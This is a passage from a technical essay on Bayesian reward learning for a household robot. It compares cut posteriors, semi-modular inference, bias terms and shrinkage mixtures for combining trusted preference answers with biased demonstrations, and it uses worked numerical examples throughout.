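The 95 per cent interval for the bias runs from 0.06 to 0.94. The older two-step method would fix w at its best estimate of 1.0 and give an interval from 0.30 to 0.70, which is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about w. Jacob and colleagues therefore describe the cut as a probabilistic version of two-step estimation.

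With no prior opinion about b, the cut makes no difference to w. Bias can explain any gap between w and the demonstrations, so the feedback term is the same for every w, and the full posterior for w also has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The cut matters when the system is too confident about the demonstrator. Suppose it assumes that b is probably close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1:

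| | Mean of w | Mean of b |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Full posterior | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Cut posterior | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The full posterior attributes most of the gap to the family's wishes and very little to the driver. The cut posterior for w is right, and it gives a better estimate of the bias, though the overconfident prior still halves that estimate. Cutting therefore prevents a bad model of the demonstrator from affecting w, but it does not fix the model.

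One use of the estimate of φ is to check the demonstration model. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, say that cutting makes model criticism easier and helps the parameters of a misspecified module keep a useful interpretation. When the prior on b is uninformative, the interval for the bias excludes zero, which is evidence against any model that treats this driver as unbiased.

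The impatient driver shows why a check is easier after a cut. After the ten turns, the full posterior predicts that he will turn towards the shelf 61 per cent of the time, which looks reasonably close to his actual 70 per cent. But it gets this close by moving w towards 1. The cut posterior keeps w where the family's answer put it and predicts 40 per cent. If this mismatch persisted over many more turns, a developer could conclude that no value of β_D the system considers can reconcile this driver with the family's wishes. The drawback is that the cut posterior predicts the driver's next turn less accurately here than the full posterior does.

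An estimate of the demonstrator's bias can also help with later tasks. Suppose the family gets a dog, and the nervous driver demonstrates how the robot should pass it. The demonstrations suggest a penalty of 2.5 per near miss with the dog, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the driver has the same bias as before, the system can subtract it and estimate the penalty at 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard deviation is larger because the system doesn't know the bias exactly. The estimate also assumes that nerves have the same effect near a dog as near a glass shelf, which the cut cannot check.

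### Why the cut counts as a coherent update

The cut changes Bayes' theorem, so it needs a justification of its own. One comes from *generalised Bayesian inference*, which replaces the likelihood with a *loss function*, a measure of how badly each parameter value fits the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker worked out in 2016 how a system should update its beliefs with such a function. The new distribution should have a low average loss but stay close to the prior, so it minimises

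average loss + KL(new distribution ‖ prior)

The solution is

new distribution ∝ prior × exp(−loss)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' theorem. Bissiri and colleagues required *order coherence*, which means that processing the data all at once or in batches must give the same result, and they showed that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement.

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, found the loss function that produces the cut posterior:

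loss(w, φ) = −log p(P | w) − log p(D | w, φ) + log p(D | w)

The first two terms are the loss for ordinary Bayesian inference. The third cancels the feedback by contributing a factor of 1/p(D | w) to exp(−loss).

This third term complicates the argument because Bissiri and colleagues assumed that the loss for all the data is the sum of the losses for the batches. The feedback term depends on the system's beliefs about φ, which change after every batch, so the losses do not simply add up. Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, show that they do add up if the system calculates each batch's loss with its latest beliefs. They prove that this weaker property is enough to make the cut order-coherent and the best update for its loss function in the sense that Bissiri and colleagues defined.

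Suppose the impatient driver makes the same ten turns again. If the system scores the new turns with its original beliefs about β_D, it removes the wrong amount of feedback, and the odds in favour of w = 5 rise by a factor of about 1.5. If it uses its updated beliefs, the odds stay at 7.4 to 1, as they would if all twenty turns had arrived together.

Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, give a different argument for the cut. Suppose a developer requires w to follow the preference posterior and wants to change as little else as possible. Of all the joint distributions of w and φ that meet this requirement, the cut posterior has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full posterior, because it keeps the full posterior's conditional distribution p(φ | w, D).

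### The objection that it is not Bayes' rule

Neither argument makes the cut Bayesian in the ordinary sense, and Nicholls and colleagues say it is not. The cut uses the demonstration model to learn about φ but not about w. Someone who believes the model should also use it to learn about w, and someone who doesn't has little reason to use it to learn about φ. Plummer concludes that a cut posterior cannot represent any one person's coherent beliefs.

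Plummer suggests that the cut posterior might instead represent a consensus between two people who see different data and exchange only summaries. In reward learning, one analyst could study the family's preferences and report a distribution for w. A second could take this report as given and study the driver, but send nothing back, perhaps because the first would not trust it. Plummer notes that scientists often do communicate through summaries, though he leaves the theory of such a consensus to others.

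The coherence argument is also limited, because Carmona and Nicholls started from the cut posterior and worked backwards to a loss function that produces it. Their result shows that the order of the data does not matter, but it does not show that this loss is the right one for learning a reward. Nicholls and colleagues admit that a loss which depends on the prior gives the discussion "a circular feeling".

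Accuracy is a better reason to cut. Frazier and Nott's theorem on gross misspecification guarantees that, with enough data, the cut posterior concentrates on the true w, while the full posterior given by Bayes' rule concentrates elsewhere. This guarantee holds only if the preference model is correct and the preferences contain enough information to identify w. A cut posterior can be coherent without meeting either condition, so coherence doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

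### Three or more channels

Many systems learn from more than two kinds of feedback. Suppose the family also corrects the robot by pushing it while it moves. Write C for these corrections, φ_C for the unknowns of the correction model and φ_D for those of the demonstration model. Liu and Goudie extend the cut to any number of modules. The developer puts the modules in order, with the more reliable ones first. The system then learns the parameters of each module given what it has already learned from the modules before it, and never revises the earlier results. If the developer trusts only the preferences, this gives

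p_cut(w, φ_D, φ_C | P, D, C) = p(w | P) × p(φ_D | w, D) × p(φ_C | w, C)

The demonstrations and the corrections each teach the system about their own model and have no effect on w or on each other.

All the channels share w, so under the cut the system learns w entirely from the first module. A developer therefore cannot rank the channels so that the preferences influence w most, the corrections less and the demonstrations least. The corrections, in second place, would have no more influence on the reward than the demonstrations in last place.

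For the corrections to inform w, the developer has to put them in the trusted module with the preferences:

p_cut(w, φ_D, φ_C | P, D, C) = p(w, φ_C | P, C) × p(φ_D | w, D)

Suppose the corrections give a normal likelihood for w centred on 1.1 with a precision of 50. The trusted module's posterior for w then has a mean of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 1.0 and 0.20 from the preferences alone. Ordinary Bayesian updating still applies within the trusted module, so any error in the correction model spreads to w just as the error in the demonstration model did before the cut.

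Choosing the wrong first module can waste the best data. Liu and Goudie give an epidemiological example in which a large main study records only a rough substitute for people's exposure to a hazard, while a much smaller study measures the exposure itself more carefully. If the small study comes first, it determines how exposure relates to the substitute, and the main study then estimates the effect on health. If the main study comes first, it determines every parameter and the small study contributes nothing. Likewise, if a developer put the demonstrations first because there were more of them, the demonstrations would determine both w and φ_D, and the family's answers would have no effect.

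The order of the suspect channels matters only if they share a parameter other than w. Suppose the driver also makes the corrections, using the same remote control, and both models share a clumsiness parameter. The system must then learn this parameter from either the demonstrations or the corrections, and Liu and Goudie recommend using the more reliable source.

Their rules also affect weights that the preferences give no information about. Suppose the reward includes a penalty for noise, but all the trips that the family compared were equally loud. The preference likelihood then doesn't depend on the noise penalty, so the penalty belongs to the demonstration module, and the system learns it from the demonstrations in the same way as φ_D. The cut therefore doesn't protect the noise penalty from a biased driver. A developer who wants that protection can keep the penalty at its prior until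 the family has compared a quiet trip with a loud one.

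## What cutting costs

A cut discards all the information the demonstrations carry about the reward. The system's estimate of a weight becomes less precise if the preferences also inform that weight, and falls back to the prior if they don't, as with the noise penalty.

### Less bias, more variance

Suppose the driver in the running example were calm, so that his demonstrations centred on the family's true w of 1.0. The full posterior would have a precision of 125 and the cut posterior only 25. The family would have to answer five times as many questions to make up the difference.

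If the driver is biased, the developer has to weigh this loss against the bias. The theorem on gross misspecification doesn't settle this, because it describes what happens with unlimited data. Frazier and Nott therefore also analyse a milder error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. Real drivers don't become less biased as the robot records more trips, but the assumption keeps the bias comparable to the random error at every sample size, as it is for a developer who cannot tell which posterior is better.

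Their Lemma 2 describes how the posterior means vary from one data set to another. Write θ for w and φ together, a subscript 0 for true values and a hat for a posterior mean. For large n,

√n (ŵ_cut − w₀) ~ N(0, I_P⁻¹)

√n (θ̂_full − θ₀) ~ N(I⁻¹m, I⁻¹)

Here I_P is the information about w from the preferences, and I is the information about θ from both channels, where *information* means precision per observation. The vector m measures how strongly the error in the demonstration model pulls on the parameters.

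The cut estimate of w is right on average but varies more than the full estimate. The full estimate has the smallest possible variance, but its average is off by an amount nobody can observe. In the running example, the pull is 100 × 0.5 = 50 and the total precision is 125, so the shift is 50/125 = 0.4.

According to the lemma, only the cut posterior for w has reliable intervals, meaning that a 95 per cent interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of data sets. Neither posterior has reliable intervals for φ. Both give biased estimates of φ, by different amounts, and the cut estimate has extra variance because it includes the uncertainty about w.

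### The break-even bias

How large must the bias be before a cut improves the estimate? With normal likelihoods, the answer takes a few lines. In this calculation, P and D stand for the precisions of the preference and demonstration likelihoods, b is the bias of the demonstrations, and the prior is flat. The *expected squared error* is the average of (estimate − true w)² over many data sets, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. The full posterior mean inherits a share D/(P + D) of the bias, so

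error of the cut = 1/P

error of the full posterior = (bD/(P + D))² + 1/(P + D)

The cut has the smaller error if

(bD/(P + D))² > 1/P − 1/(P + D) = D/(P(P + D))

Multiplying both sides by (P + D)²/D² gives

b² > 1/P + 1/D

With P = 25 and D = 100, the break-even bias is √0.05, or about 0.22.

| Bias b | Squared error, full posterior | Squared error, cut | How often the full posterior's 95% interval contains the true w |
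|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.0144 | 0.040 | 85% |
| 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.040 | Under 1% |

The nervous driver's bias of 0.5 is well above the break-even point, so cutting him out reduces the error by about three quarters. If his bias were 0.1, cutting him out would nearly triple the error.

The last column shows that at the break-even point, where the two posterior means are equally accurate, the full posterior's interval already misses the true value more than half the time. A robot that acts on its uncertainty, for example by asking for help when it is unsure, therefore has reason to cut at a smaller bias than the rule suggests.

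Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study the same trade-off in medicine, where researchers may want to combine a small randomised trial with a large observational study. They call the largest bias at which a combined estimate still improves on the unbiased one the *bias threshold*. They explain that no method of combining two estimates of a single unknown number can improve on the unbiased estimate at every level of bias.

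They also point out that the error from weighting by precision, as the full posterior does, has no upper limit. In the running example, a cut multiplies the squared error by five at worst, when the driver has no bias. Keeping a driver with a bias of 2 multiplies it by 64. A developer who knows little about the driver may prefer to cut, because the loss from cutting is bounded.

The quantity 1/P + 1/D is also the variance of the gap between the two channels' estimates. A bias at the break-even point is therefore only one standard deviation of that gap, which makes it hard to distinguish from chance.

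The threshold depends on how much data each channel provides. Four times as much data from each lowers it to 0.11. Unlimited demonstrations with no further preferences lower it only to 0.20, because the preferences are still as noisy. If the family had answered so few questions that P was 1, the threshold would rise to about 1.0, and even the nervous driver would improve the estimate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) makes the general point that a misspecified module can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias when the trusted module has little information about a parameter.

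Frazier and Nott confirmed the pattern in a simulation. The trusted module had 100 observations of an unknown mean, and the suspect module had 1,000, some of which they contaminated with a downward bias. Over 1,000 repetitions at each level of contamination, the full posterior had the smaller squared error at low levels and the cut posterior at high levels. But in the original version of the example, which they adapted from Bayarri, Berger and Liu, even a moderate bias made the cut posterior better.

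*Fast Approximate Modular Inference for Option Price Prediction* (2024) describes a case in finance where cutting discards a lot of useful information. The cut makes the estimates more robust by stopping option prices from informing the parameters of the model for the underlying asset. Developers can instead give the suspect data partial weight.

### What each channel can identify

As P approaches zero, the break-even bias grows without limit. This happens for any weight that the preferences give no information about.

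A reward is *partially identifiable* if several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
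|---|---|
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and changes that keep the average reward of every action the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping that changes all returns by the same amount, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of partial trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of partial trajectories | The scale of the reward at least, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

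*Potential shaping* attaches a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The earlier detour through B was an example, with Φ(B) = 100 and γ = 0.9. Demonstrations cannot reveal this change in the reward, but a comparison of partial trajectories can, because one of the trajectories may stop at B.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one trajectory is. If the family picks the hall 88 per cent of the time, the difference in return is moderate, whereas if they always pick it, the difference could be any size. This depends on the Bradley–Terry model correctly describing how mistakes arise.

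On this analysis, a cut need not reduce coverage. If the family compared every pair of trajectories often enough, their answers would determine everything that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations determine, and more. In practice, families answer only a few questions, so a cut loses whatever the demonstrations covered that those questions did not.

Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. They prove that combining such sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either leaves alone. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest that feedback from several environments could reduce ambiguity more.

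*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) represents each kind of feedback as the set of reward functions compatible with it. Combining several kinds means taking the intersection of their sets, so dropping one either enlarges the set of possible reward functions or leaves it unchanged.

A smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. Suppose the system assumes that the impatient driver never errs. A turn towards the shelf then implies that w is at most 3. If the family prefers the slow shelf trip to the fast one, w is at least 4, and no value satisfies both conditions. Without the driver's demonstrations, the set contains every w of at least 4, including the true value of 5.

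### When no question varies a feature

Suppose the running example also includes noise, because the robot rattles when it crosses tiles:

R(ξ) = −(seconds) − w × (near misses) − u × (noisy stretches)

The true values are w = 1.0 and u = 2.0. As before, the family has compared only trips that were equally loud. The prior for u is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The nervous driver's demonstrations still suggest that w is 1.5, with a precision of 100.

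What they reveal about u depends on the house. If some quiet routes differ from loud ones only in the time they take, his choices give a correct reading of 2.0. If the quiet routes also have more near misses, his choices reveal only the difference u − w. He drives as if w were 1.5, so this reading is 0.5, although the true difference is 1.0. Let either reading have a precision of 100. The posterior means are then:

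| | w | u, if noise varies separately | u, if quiet routes have more near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Full posterior | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Cut for the whole reward | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut for w only | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Applying the cut to the whole reward returns u to its prior. A robot that plans with the posterior means would then cross any number of noisy tiles to save a second.

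The compromise in the last row, with u in the demonstration module, follows from Liu and Goudie's rules, and other versions of the theory also allow it. *Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Copula Models* (2023) defines the cut for a parameter vector split into two parts, even when all the data come from one source. Frazier and Nott's general version requires only that one factor of the likelihood depend on the protected parameters alone.

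This compromise gives the right answer for both weights when noise varies independently of near misses. When quieter routes have more near misses, it moves the driver's bias from w to u. The driver dreads near misses and accepts noise to avoid them. With w held near 1.0, the system can account for his choices only by underestimating how much noise bothers the family. It estimates u at 1.5, which is less accurate than the full posterior's 1.9, and the squared errors of the two weights add up to 0.25 instead of 0.17.

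Lemma 2 also states that the cut has less squared bias for the suspect module's parameters. The noise penalty is an exception here, and the lemma's formulas give the same two values for it. Cutting only some weights is therefore safe only if the driver's bias in those weights doesn't distort what his choices reveal about the others. The robot avoids this problem if it asks a question about noise.

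### DemPref puts demonstrations first

In DemPref, the demonstrations decide what the robot asks. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced the algorithm, and Bıyık and colleagues developed it further. It does the reverse of a cut. The robot computes a posterior for w from the demonstrations and uses it as the prior for the preferences. It then looks for the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

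information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The gain is high when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would find the question easy. After each answer, the robot updates its belief and chooses another question. It stops when no question has enough gain to justify what it requires, such as the time a person needs to answer.

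DemPref produces the ordinary full posterior for a given set of questions and answers, regardless of the order of the data. The order matters because it affects which questions the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that questions chosen after the demonstrations yield at least as much information as questions chosen before them. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a robot that already knows something can choose better questions. This argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because DemPref chooses each question without planning ahead, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has no general guarantee.

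Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in simulations of a car, a lunar lander and a robot arm called Fetch. They measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones, and ran each condition eight times:

| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

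Bıyık and colleagues later compared the two orders directly, with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 runs per task. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but the differences were small.

These results are weak evidence about biased people, because the simulated demonstrations came from a planner that tried to maximise the true reward. The Fetch arm task came closest to testing a faulty channel, since good demonstrations are harder to produce there. Three demonstrations gave worse results than one, but better results than none. Palan and colleagues explain that several poor demonstrations concentrate the prior further from the true reward, which slows learning from the preferences. Bıyık and colleagues may have limited the damage by using a low β_D of 0.02, compared with 1 for preferences.

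Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to teach a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preference questions. They rated the robot trained with questions as better at the task (p = 0.0201). Many had struggled with the remote control, and several of the robots trained only on demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that they never tried to reach the goal. The study supports adding preferences to demonstrations, but it didn't test whether adding demonstrations to preferences helps, because no robot was trained on questions alone.

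The practice has since become part of standard software. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) cites the theorem as the reason its preference-learning library starts from demonstrations, though users can also start from preferences alone.

### Questions chosen with a biased prior

The theorem measures information as the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty, assuming that its models are right. If they are wrong, the robot can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, study this problem in psychology experiments where a computer chooses each question. They write that the prior leads "two lives" because it is the starting point for inference and also guides the choice of questions, so a wrong prior can cause errors in both.

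If a developer runs DemPref and cuts the demonstrations afterwards, the demonstrations no longer count as evidence about w, but they have already influenced which questions the robot asked the family. The answers remain valid because the probability of an answer given w and the question doesn't depend on why the robot asked. If the preference model is right, p(w) × p(P | w) still gives the correct posterior, though the answers may contain less information than they could have.

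Suppose each question offers a choice between a trip with one near miss and a trip that takes t seconds longer but has none. An answer is most informative when t is close to the true w. With β_P = 5 and w = 1.0, an answer at t = 1.0 adds 6.25 to the precision, so four answers reach 25. A robot that relies on the nervous driver asks about t = 1.5. The family then picks the slower trip only 8 per cent of the time, and each answer adds just 1.75. At that rate, reaching 25 would take about 14 answers. The family's answers do move t towards 1.0, but slowly, because the demonstrations have a precision of 100.

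DemPref's stopping rule can cause a bigger loss. Suppose the demonstrations have reduced the standard deviations of w and u to 0.1 each. A question that trades seconds against one near miss or one noisy stretch is then worth at most about 0.04 bits. If the rule requires a question to be worth at least 0.1 bits, the robot asks nothing, and cutting the demonstrations later leaves both weights at their priors. Under the wide prior for u, a question about noise would have been worth almost one bit.

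A developer who expects to cut can choose the questions with the cut posterior from the start, but then the demonstrations no longer reduce the number of questions needed. Palan and colleagues found that a robot without a demonstration needed two to three and a half times as many questions as one with a demonstration. Another option, which neither DemPref paper tests, is to use the demonstrations to choose questions but not as evidence about w. This keeps some of the reduction if the demonstrations are good.

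In simulations by Sloman and colleagues, adaptive questions gave better parameter estimates than other ways of choosing questions, even with a wrong prior. When the aim was to choose between models, however, a wrong prior could favour the wrong model, and adaptive questions made this worse. The same answers may therefore be good enough to estimate w but misleading as a test of the demonstration model.

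The reassurance also depends on the preference likelihood being well specified. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows that when the likelihood is misspecified, the adaptive choice of questions can itself bias the estimate. Assuming noisier answers in the model reduces this bias, which is another reason to set β_P on the low side.

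Palan and colleagues tested a way of using demonstrations that could still work under a cut. In their "iterated correction" method, the robot includes the person's own demonstration among the options in a question. If the person prefers a new trajectory, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. The method helped most when the demonstrations were poor. Starting from the worst of 100 demonstrations, 10 questions with this method were as good as about 20 without it for the lunar lander, and as good as far more than 25 for the car. In these tests, the demonstration also served as the prior. Under a cut, it would be only an option in the question, and the system would learn about w only from the person's choice.

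## Letting demonstrations count in part

Neither the cut nor the full posterior suits a driver who is only slightly biased. Statisticians have developed methods that use part of the evidence in the demonstrations by weakening the suspect likelihood, modelling its bias, or mixing the full and cut posteriors.

### Semi-modular inference

Carmona and Nicholls call their method *semi-modular inference*. The developer sets an *influence parameter* η between 0 and 1, and the system then learns in two stages.

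In the first stage, it learns w from the preferences at full strength and from the demonstrations at reduced strength, by raising the demonstration likelihood to the power η. That likelihood also depends on the demonstrator parameters, so the system uses a temporary copy of them, φ̃:

p_η(w, φ̃ | P, D) ∝ p(w, φ̃) × p(P | w) × p(D | w, φ̃)^η

In the second stage, it throws the copy away, keeps the distribution of w, and learns φ again from the demonstrations at full strength:

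p_smi(w, φ | P, D) = p_η(w | P, D) × p(φ | w, D)

A power of 0.5 halves the log-likelihood, so for any given φ̃ ten turns at the kitchen door count as much as five turns in the same proportions. At η = 0 the demonstration likelihood is 1 for every w, which gives the cut posterior, and η = 1 gives the full posterior. Values in between give semi-modular posteriors. These are not Bayesian in the ordinary sense, but Carmona and Nicholls prove that they are order-coherent, as the cut posterior is.

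The table applies this to the small version of the kitchen door example, with one answer from the family and ten turns by the impatient driver. The true w is 5, and β_D is either 0.2 or 0.5.

| η | Probability that w = 5 | Probability that β_D = 0.2, learned again | Probability that β_D = 0.2, temporary copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 1 (full posterior) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

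When the driver's turns count at half strength (η = 0.5), they weaken the evidence from the family's answer but no longer outweigh it. The correct value remains the most probable for any η below about 0.69.

The last column shows why the second stage matters. A *power posterior*, an older method, stops after the first stage and reports the temporary copy. Lowering η then reduces what the system learns about the driver as well as the family. At η = 0 it learns nothing about the driver, so β_D stays at its prior. But ten turns are good evidence about how this driver steers, even if they are poor evidence about what the family wants. A developer who needs only w can stop after the first stage, as Carmona and Nicholls point out, because the second stage doesn't change the distribution of w.

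Lowering either η or β_D makes demonstrations count for less, but lowering β_D also changes which w fits them best. Suppose a driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 and w = 5, so he turns towards the hall 82 per cent of the time. With the right β_D, the demonstration likelihood peaks at w = 5, and raising it to a power η between 0 and 1 flattens the peak without moving it. If the developer instead assumes β_D = 0.25, which describes a more careless driver, the peak moves to w = 8, the only value that then predicts the 82 per cent.

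Nicholls and colleagues compare raising a likelihood to a power with two other ways of weakening it. The first averages over φ before raising the feedback term to a power. At half strength in the kitchen door example, this gives w = 5 a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.61. This method is simple to write down, but they say they have "no idea how to implement it in practice". The second blurs each suspect observation with random noise. For normal likelihoods with a normally distributed bias, all three methods give the same family of distributions.

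### The best power

In the running example, the preferences have a precision of P = 25, and the demonstrations have a precision of D = 100 and a bias of b. Raising a normal likelihood to the power η multiplies its precision by η, so the demonstrations receive a share

a = ηD / (P + ηD)

of the weight in the posterior mean. The preference estimate has an expected squared error of 1/P, and the demonstration estimate has one of 1/D + b². Their random errors are independent, so the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

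(1 − a)²/P + a²(1/D + b²)

This is smallest when the weights are inversely proportional to the two errors:

ηD / P = (1/P) / (1/D + b²)

Solving for η gives

η = (1/D) / (1/D + b²)

The best power is therefore the share of the demonstrations' squared error that comes from chance. It is 0.5 for a driver with a bias of 0.1 and 0.04 for the nervous driver, whose bias is 0.5.

Counting demonstrations in part helps most when the full and cut posteriors are about equally accurate. At the break-even bias of 0.22, both have a squared error of 0.040, and a power of 0.17 reduces it to 0.024. For the nervous driver, the best power only reduces the cut posterior's error from 0.040 to 0.035.

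The best power also falls as demonstrations accumulate. At that power, the demonstrations contribute a precision of

ηD = 1 / (1/D + b²)

which can never exceed 1/b². For the nervous driver the limit is 4, however long he drives. One well-chosen question to the family can add 6.25.

A developer who keeps η fixed as data accumulate loses this protection. With η = 0.04 and a hundred times as much data from both channels, the 95 per cent posterior interval for w runs from 1.03 to 1.11 and excludes the true value, so the power has reduced the error but not removed it. Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*. In an ordinary power posterior with one source of data, the power normally affects only the width of the distribution in large samples. In their semi-modular posterior,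 the influence parameter also determines the value on which the posterior concentrates, and they explain that the same is true of Carmona and Nicholls's version.

### An explicit bias term

The formula for the best power contains b, which the developer doesn't know. One response is to put the bias into the demonstration model and give it a prior. Suppose the demonstrations centre on w + b, and b has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Averaging over b leaves a normal likelihood for w with precision

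1 / (1/D + τ²)

A power of η = (1/D) / (1/D + τ²) has exactly the same effect on w. This is the formula for the best power with τ² in place of b². A developer who thinks biases of about 0.5 are typical can therefore set τ to 0.5 and use ordinary Bayesian inference. A flat prior for the bias makes τ infinite and η zero, which is why the cut made no difference to w earlier, when the prior was flat.

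The next table shows the expected squared error for two choices of τ:

| Actual bias b | Full posterior | τ = 0.1 (η = 0.5) | τ = 0.5 (η = 0.04) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 1.79 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The break-even rule extends to this case. Partial use of the demonstrations beats the cut as long as

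b² < 1/P + 1/D + 2τ²

With τ = 0.5, this holds for any bias up to 0.74. So a cautious prior keeps some of the benefit of the demonstrations over a wide range of biases, and does worse than the cut only when the bias is well beyond what the developer expected.

The bias term has two advantages over a fixed power. First, it describes an error that all of a driver's demonstrations share, so the posterior does not treat the error as one that more demonstrations would average out. With τ = 0.5 and a hundred times as much data from both channels, the posterior mean is 1.001, whereas it stays at 1.07 with a fixed power of 0.04. Second, a bias term can have a direction, so a good prior for it corrects the demonstrations, while a power can only reduce their influence. Suppose the developer knows from other households that nervous drivers overstate w by about 0.4, give or take 0.2. With that prior,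 the posterior for w has a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.20 under the cut.

The disadvantage is that someone has to specify the form of the error. A constant shift suits the nervous driver in this example, but not a driver who misjudges only slippery floors. A power and a bias term are also exactly equivalent only for normal likelihoods, and Boltzmann likelihoods are not normal.

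### When the bias prior is too tight

An explicit bias term can fail badly if the developer is too sure the bias is small. Bayarri, Berger and Liu built the standard example, in which a small clean data set measures an unknown quantity and a larger one measures the same quantity plus a bias. Jacob and colleagues simulated it with 100 clean and 1,000 biased observations, all with a standard deviation of 1. The true quantity was 0 and the true bias was 1, but the prior for the bias had a mean of 0 and standard deviation of only 0.1.

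The clean observations averaged 0.06 and the biased ones 1.04. With these averages, the posterior means are:

| | Quantity | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 |
| Full posterior | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Cut posterior | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The full posterior splits the gap almost evenly between the quantity and the bias, and places the quantity about seven standard deviations from the truth. The prior has the same effect on the quantity as a power of η = 0.09. A bias of 1 requires a power of 0.001, so the suspect data has about 90 times too much influence.

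Jacob and colleagues also measured how well each distribution predicted the clean data, using a logarithmic score in which higher is better. The posterior from the clean data alone scored −144.5 and the full posterior −165. Even the prior, which uses no data, scored better than the full posterior, at −151.4. The full posterior predicted the biased data better than the cut distribution did, scoring −1,423 against −1,443. Those predictions depend only on the sum of the quantity and the bias, which the full posterior estimates well even though it gets both wrong.

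The fault here is in a prior, and enough clean data would correct it. Nicholls and colleagues note that the full posterior, the cut posterior and those in between all concentrate on the true values as both data sets grow in proportion. Without a bias term in the model, only the cut posterior does, as the running example showed. But a developer with a limited number of answers from the family can't rely on this convergence. If τ is 0.1 and the driver's bias is 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for w contains the true value in only about 13 per cent of data sets.

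### Mixing the full and the cut posterior

Frazier and Nott let the observed disagreement between the channels decide how much the suspect data count. They mix the two posteriors for w,

p_ω(w | P, D) = (1 − ω) × p_cut(w | P) + ω × p(w | P, D)

and then learn φ given w, as before. The *pooling weight* ω is the share of the full posterior in the mixture. For a single weight, their formula is

ω = (cut variance − full variance) / (gap between the two means)²

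with a maximum of 1. The numerator is the variance that the demonstrations save. The denominator grows when they move the estimate a long way from the preferences. In the running example, ω = (0.040 − 0.008) / 0.4² = 0.2, and the mean of the mixture is 1.08. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls the reliable but noisy estimate part of the way towards the precise but biased one.

Even an unbiased driver would produce some gap by chance. In the example, the squared gap for such a driver would average 0.032, which equals the numerator. So the mixture uses only the full posterior when the gap is no larger than one standard deviation of the chance gap.

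Raising the demonstration likelihood to a power gives a power posterior with a single bell curve between the two channels. The mixture instead has one peak at 1.0, from the cut posterior, and a second near 1.4, from the full posterior. Its standard deviation is 0.24, larger than the cut posterior's 0.20. Unlike the full posterior, the mixture therefore becomes less certain when the channels disagree. A robot could use the second peak as a reason to ask the family another question.

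When the misspecification is severe, ω falls towards zero as data accumulate, and the mixture converges to the cut posterior. With a hundred times as much data from both channels, ω would be 0.002. The developer gets this protection without adjusting anything, whereas they would have to adjust a power.

### The guarantee and its dimension condition

Frazier and Nott compare the methods by their *posterior risk*, which is the loss (for example, squared error) averaged over the posterior and then over data sets. They calculate it for large samples, under the milder kind of misspecification that shrinks as data accumulate. Their Theorem 1 states that the shrinkage posterior never has a higher risk than the cut posterior, however large this error is, provided that

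tr(M) ≥ 2‖M‖

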